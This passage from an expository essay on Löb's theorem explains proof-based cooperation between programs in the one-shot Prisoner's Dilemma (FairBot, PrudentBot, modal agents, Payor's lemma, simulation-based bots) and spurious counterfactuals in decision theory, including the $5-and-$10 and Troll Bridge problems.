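- If a proof has ℓ symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists using a number of symbols proportional to ℓ.

The last assumption, a limited form of Rule 3 from Löb's proof, is the hardest to establish. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version for their system instead of assuming it, with the number of symbols at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This is enough because the argument applies the rule only to very short proofs, whose length is at most a power of log k.

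They checked the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The limited form of Rule 3 took up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote.

The check is useful because Critch's published proof had a gap. In July 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine was using AI models to collect open problems when one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found the gap and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine (2026) describes this in *Math for AI Safety*, and his phrase "repaired cooperation argument" for FairBot most likely refers to it. He also says that Critch's theorem requires an "internal domination", which probably means that the proof system itself must be able to prove that the search limit eventually exceeds the length of the proofs involved.

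Nobody knows how large k has to be. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues shows that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. A threshold taken directly from their argument would probably be enormous, since even (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 2¹⁰⁸, but the true threshold may be far smaller. Levine lists the question as an open problem and suggests starting by finding the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system. Even a modest k could be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

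DupocBot also has trouble with opponents that cooperate only because a search has failed. CupodTrollBot, for example, looks for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove this, DupocBot has to show, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails.

Such a short proof doesn't always exist. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Any proof it found would have a false conclusion, so in a sound system it finds none and defects. The program therefore defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows this. It is an open question whether DupocBot can find a proof about CupodTrollBot. If it can, PA can prove in about k symbols that PA has no proof of a contradiction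 in up to about k symbols, and nobody knows whether such short proofs exist.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof requires the self-referential sentence Ψ and the laborious Rule 3. James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without either. By Payor's lemma, which has a short proof, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

1. x → (□x → x), by elementary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by Rules 1 and 2 from line 1.
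3. □(□x → x) → x, which is what we supposed.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by Rule 1 from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, let x be "everyone cooperates", and let each program in a group of any size cooperate exactly when it can prove □x → x. This formula says that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates. If □x → x is provable, every program finds a proof of it and cooperates, so x is true. This gives line 3, so by the lemma PA proves x.

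Self-reference remains, but it is now in the programs, because x is about programs whose code mentions x. Quining handles it there, and the proof itself is much simpler. The lemma also applies to any other meaning of the box that obeys Rules 1 and 2, even if Rule 3 fails.

*Is there only one FairBot?* argues that Payor's programs use a condition equivalent to FairBot's, though they look more cautious. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □x → x, it also proves x. Conversely, if PA proves x, it trivially proves □x → x. So a program that searches for a proof of □x → x acts the same way as one that searches for a proof of x, at least when the searches have no limit.

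### Simulating the opponent

Another approach returns to simulation but uses randomness to avoid the endless regress. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice.

When this program plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating anything. The program that was running it copies this choice, and so on up the chain, until both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average.

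The program can be exploited slightly, because with probability ε it cooperates even with DefectBot. But DefectBot gains only 3ε on average, or 0.03 points if ε is 1%, whereas a player who cooperates gets 2. Two copies of the program are therefore still an equilibrium when ε is small.

Simulation needs no proof search, and like FairBot it depends on what the opponent does, not on how its code is written. Levine reports that its supporters consider it more robust than the Löbian approach and "less mind-bending". However, Oesterheld's program achieves only some of the outcomes possible with CliqueBot's method, and it doesn't generally work with three or more players. Cooper and colleagues extended it to larger groups and showed that simulation can achieve the full range of outcomes if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not all of them otherwise.

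## Modal agents, PrudentBot and misleading proofs about one's own action

FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues think it is too tempting to treat these programs as people, which may make this fault look like decency. In their deliberately silly counterexample, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would infect your friends. The virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and make you ill enough to need hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With the right payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks you should infect your friends in return for the virus not mutating.

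Many things behave in a fixed way that happens to suit us, and we don't usually owe them anything for it. If you did care about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would change, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if it finds both of the following proofs, and otherwise defects.

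- A proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. The DefectBot test makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger system, PA+1, because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and doesn't find one. Since it is false that DefectBot cooperates, proving that the search fails amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would defect against FairBot and its own copies.

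Programs that search only proofs of limited length can't use this remedy because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, they can lengthen their search but have no stronger system to move to.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues use the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, to work out matches like these without examining code. Its formulas contain variables, the usual logical connectives and the box. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary logic, Rule 2 from Löb's proof, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Its rules of inference are modus ponens and Rule 1. GL has no numbers or codes, but if it proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the variables with sentences of arithmetic and reading the box as "PA proves".

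Let X(Y) be the sentence "X cooperates with Y", let ⊤ be a trivial truth, and let ⊥ be a contradiction. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and the four programs have these definitions:

- CooperateBot(X) ↔ ⊤
- DefectBot(X) ↔ ⊥
- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses the DefectBot test, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

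In general, X is a *modal agent* of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a GL formula φ with every variable inside a box, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

A modal agent's choice depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's choices against the agent itself and against some simpler agents. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0 because their formulas refer to no simpler agents. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula refers to DefectBot.

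The requirement about boxes rules out definitions with no solution or more than one. If one program copied its opponent's move and the other did the opposite, the copier's move p would have to satisfy p ↔ ¬p, which is impossible. Two copiers would give p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false. The *fixed-point theorem* for GL guarantees that if every p in φ(p) is inside a box, then GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ) for some formula ψ that doesn't contain p, and that any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, and the solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥.

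In a match between modal agents X and Y, each agent's formula refers to the other's choice. Substituting one formula into the other gives a single equation for X(Y), with X(Y) only inside boxes. Any matches against simpler agents have lower rank, so we can solve them first. The theorem then guarantees that the match has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the two formulas and not on the programming language or the details of the code.

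CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Suppose someone writes a program with slightly different code that also cooperates only with the original CliqueBot. The two programs act alike against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the rewritten version, a distinction that a modal agent can't make.

### Working out a match

A simple way to solve these equations is to imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ holds at a world exactly when φ holds at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every □φ holds there, even □⊥. From world 1 on, □⊥ fails, because ⊥ fails at world 0. Similarly, □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on.

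PA proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula holds at every world, and PA+1 proves it exactly when it holds at every world from 1 on. To find out what the programs do, we look at worlds far enough up the chain that the answer no longer changes. We use these worlds because Barasz and colleagues assume that PA, PA+1 and so on are all consistent, which makes □⊥, □□⊥ and the rest false.

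Here is FairBot against PrudentBot.

1. FairBot(DefectBot) is equivalent to □⊥, so it holds at world 0 and fails from world 1 on.
2. So ¬□⊥ → ¬FairBot(DefectBot) holds at every world, and FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
3. What remains is PrudentBot(FairBot) ↔ □FairBot(PrudentBot) and FairBot(PrudentBot) ↔ □PrudentBot(FairBot).
4. Both sentences hold at world 0. If both hold at every world below n, then both hold at world n. So they hold at every world, and the two programs cooperate.

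If the DefectBot test used PA alone, it would require ¬FairBot(DefectBot) to hold at every lower world. This fails at world 0, so PrudentBot would defect from world 1 on.

CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so PrudentBot's action against it depends only on the DefectBot test. That test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 but defects from world 2 on. In reality it defects and gets a payoff of 3.

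| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| FairBot(DefectBot) | true | false | false |
| FairBot(PrudentBot) | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot(FairBot) | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot(CooperateBot) | true | true | false |

PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PrudentBot(DefectBot) is equivalent to □⊥ too. Two members of Barasz's team wrote a program that computes the outcome for any two reasonably simple modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean in 2026, but only for proof searches of unlimited length.

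PrudentBot misses some chances to cooperate. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, the variant's formula is □□⊥, which still holds at world 1, so PA+1 can't prove that the variant defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, though the variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. Using PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would solve this case without making PrudentBot less safe, but PrudentBot would still defect against a variant with three boxes.

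### Obstacles to a best agent

No modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, so PrudentBot needs to refer to another agent, and it uses DefectBot. To see why, suppose X has rank 0 and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does, so PA can also prove that FairBot cooperates with X. X's action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent plays against X, and PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate. So X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

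Barasz and colleagues also asked whether some modal agent is the best. They found obstacles to many natural definitions of "best" but left open whether a satisfactory one exists. No program can do best against every other program, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Modal agents can't single out a program by its code, but they can reward odd behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

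JustBot shows why testing only against modal agents can be misleading. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot. But JustBot has the same formula as FairBot, so no modal agent can tell them apart or exploit JustBot.

WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each number K. Each defects at worlds 0 to K, and at a higher world it cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower world from K on. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, then for a large enough K it also defects against WaitFairBot at world K, because its choice there depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot. That defection makes WaitFairBot defect at every higher world. So every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, as it should, misses out on cooperation with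 some WaitFairBot.

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, because one should expect to meet programs that ignore their opponents and programs that respond to predictions about them, but not a naturally occurring TrollBot. This seems reasonable to me, but it is a guess about which opponents exist, and they had no elegant way to formalize it.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" answers "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether its results show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs exchange their code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited searches may need impossibly long computations. People's ability to read each other is only slightly similar to reading source code. Governments and corporations may be closer to these programs, but applying the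 theorems to them wouldn't be straightforward either.

### The $5 and the $10

FairBot benefits from a proof that makes itself true. LaVictoire's third direct application of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of this kind that do harm.

Suppose an agent knows its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It first searches PA for a proof of the sentence φ: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof, and the $10 otherwise. This agent takes the $5, even though the $10 is really worth 10.

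1. Suppose PA proves φ. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if PA proves φ, φ is true. PA can follow this argument from the agent's code, so it proves □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

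PA proves "if the agent takes the $10 it gets 0", and this is true because the agent never takes the $10. The mistake is to treat it as information about what taking the $10 would lead to.

The chain of worlds gives the same answer. Let T be "the agent takes the $10". Since taking the $10 yields 10, φ is equivalent to ¬T, and the agent's code amounts to T ↔ ¬□¬T. At world 0, □¬T holds, so T fails. If T fails at every world below n, then □¬T holds at n, so T fails there too. The agent therefore takes the $5 at every world.

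The wiki page *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses its title as the name for estimates of an action's value that are too low and can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling. If the agent first looked for a proof that the $5 yields 0 and the $10 yields 10, and took the $10 on finding one, the same argument would show that it takes the $10. An agent that acts on the first such comparison it can prove may therefore do well or badly depending on the order of its search.

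### Starting from the best outcome

One remedy is to make the agent "play chicken" with its own proofs by immediately taking any action it proves it won't take. A proof that it won't take an action would then have a false conclusion, so a sound system contains no such proof. This means the agent can't prove φ, because it can easily prove that taking the $10 yields 10, and together with φ this would prove that it doesn't take the $10.

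*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes another remedy, an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action for a proof that taking the action leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. With the $5 and the $10, it first looks for a way to get 10. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so the search succeeds at this stage. A proof that taking the $5 yields 10 couldn't lead the agent to take the $5, since it would then get 5 and PA would have proved something false. So the agent takes the $10 without ever searching for a proof that either action yields 0.

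More generally, suppose that PA proves the agent won't take some action. Then PA also proves that this action leads to the best possible outcome, because a false condition implies anything. The agent's search therefore finds a proof for the best outcome. The agent can't take the action that PA has ruled out, so it takes another that provably leads to the best outcome, and gets it. If PA doesn't rule out any action, no misleading proofs of this kind exist.

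This agent can also cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both copies must make the same move, so neither move leads to a payoff of 3, but PA proves that cooperating leads to 2. The proofs cover the agent's copies wherever they are, so the agent doesn't have to find them first.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a post by Slepnev under the name cousin_it, formalizes the idea in provability logic. In the simplest case, the agent has one action A, one desired outcome O, and the rule A ↔ □(A → O). If O is equivalent to A, the agent acts and O holds. If O is equivalent to ¬A, then A holds only at world 0, so the agent refrains and O holds again.

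In reply, Benja Fallenstein gave general definitions. A *decision theory* is a list of formulas that determine the agent's actions, with every variable inside a box. A *decision problem* is a list of formulas that determine the outcomes from the actions, and its variables don't need to be inside boxes. The definitions differ because the world can run the agent, whereas the agent has to reason about the world. Substituting the problem into the theory leaves the actions inside boxes, so by the fixed-point theorem every decision theory gives exactly one answer to every decision problem.

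Fallenstein also corrected Slepnev's original claim that misleading proofs never arise. If PA proves that the agent will take the $10, it also proves that taking the $5 would yield 10. This does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome.

### What remains unsolved

Soares and Fallenstein's guarantee covers only an agent that reasons about its own choice. Suppose we use the same procedure to advise a program that always plays Low, where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1 respectively. PA proves that the program doesn't play Med, so it also proves that if the program plays Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

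The procedure also assumes that the agent can tell whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always do. It may fail if no proof connects an action to a good outcome, for instance because chance affects the outcome or because other agents are searching for proofs about this one. An agent that used probabilities instead would need to calculate the expected result of an action given that it takes that action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, it would have to condition on an event of probability zero.

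Troll Bridge is a harder problem. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Since PA is consistent, crossing is safe. But under Slepnev's rule the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing leads to 10, which gives A ↔ □(A → ¬□⊥), where A means that the agent crosses. At world 0, A holds and ¬□⊥ fails, so the implication fails there. A therefore fails at every higher world, and the agent stays put.

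A is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent can prove that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This goes beyond reasonable caution from an agent that can't prove PA consistent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* finds the probabilistic version especially troubling, because the agent refuses to cross however confident it is that PA is consistent.

The essay proposes separating what an agent expects if it takes an action from what it can prove would follow. The two should agree in real situations, since otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money overall. But they could differ inside the hypothetical reasoning that Löb's theorem relies on. There, a proof that crossing is disastrous wouldn't have to stop the agent from crossing, so that conclusion would no longer be self-fulfilling. The essay leaves open how to build an agent that reasons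 this way.
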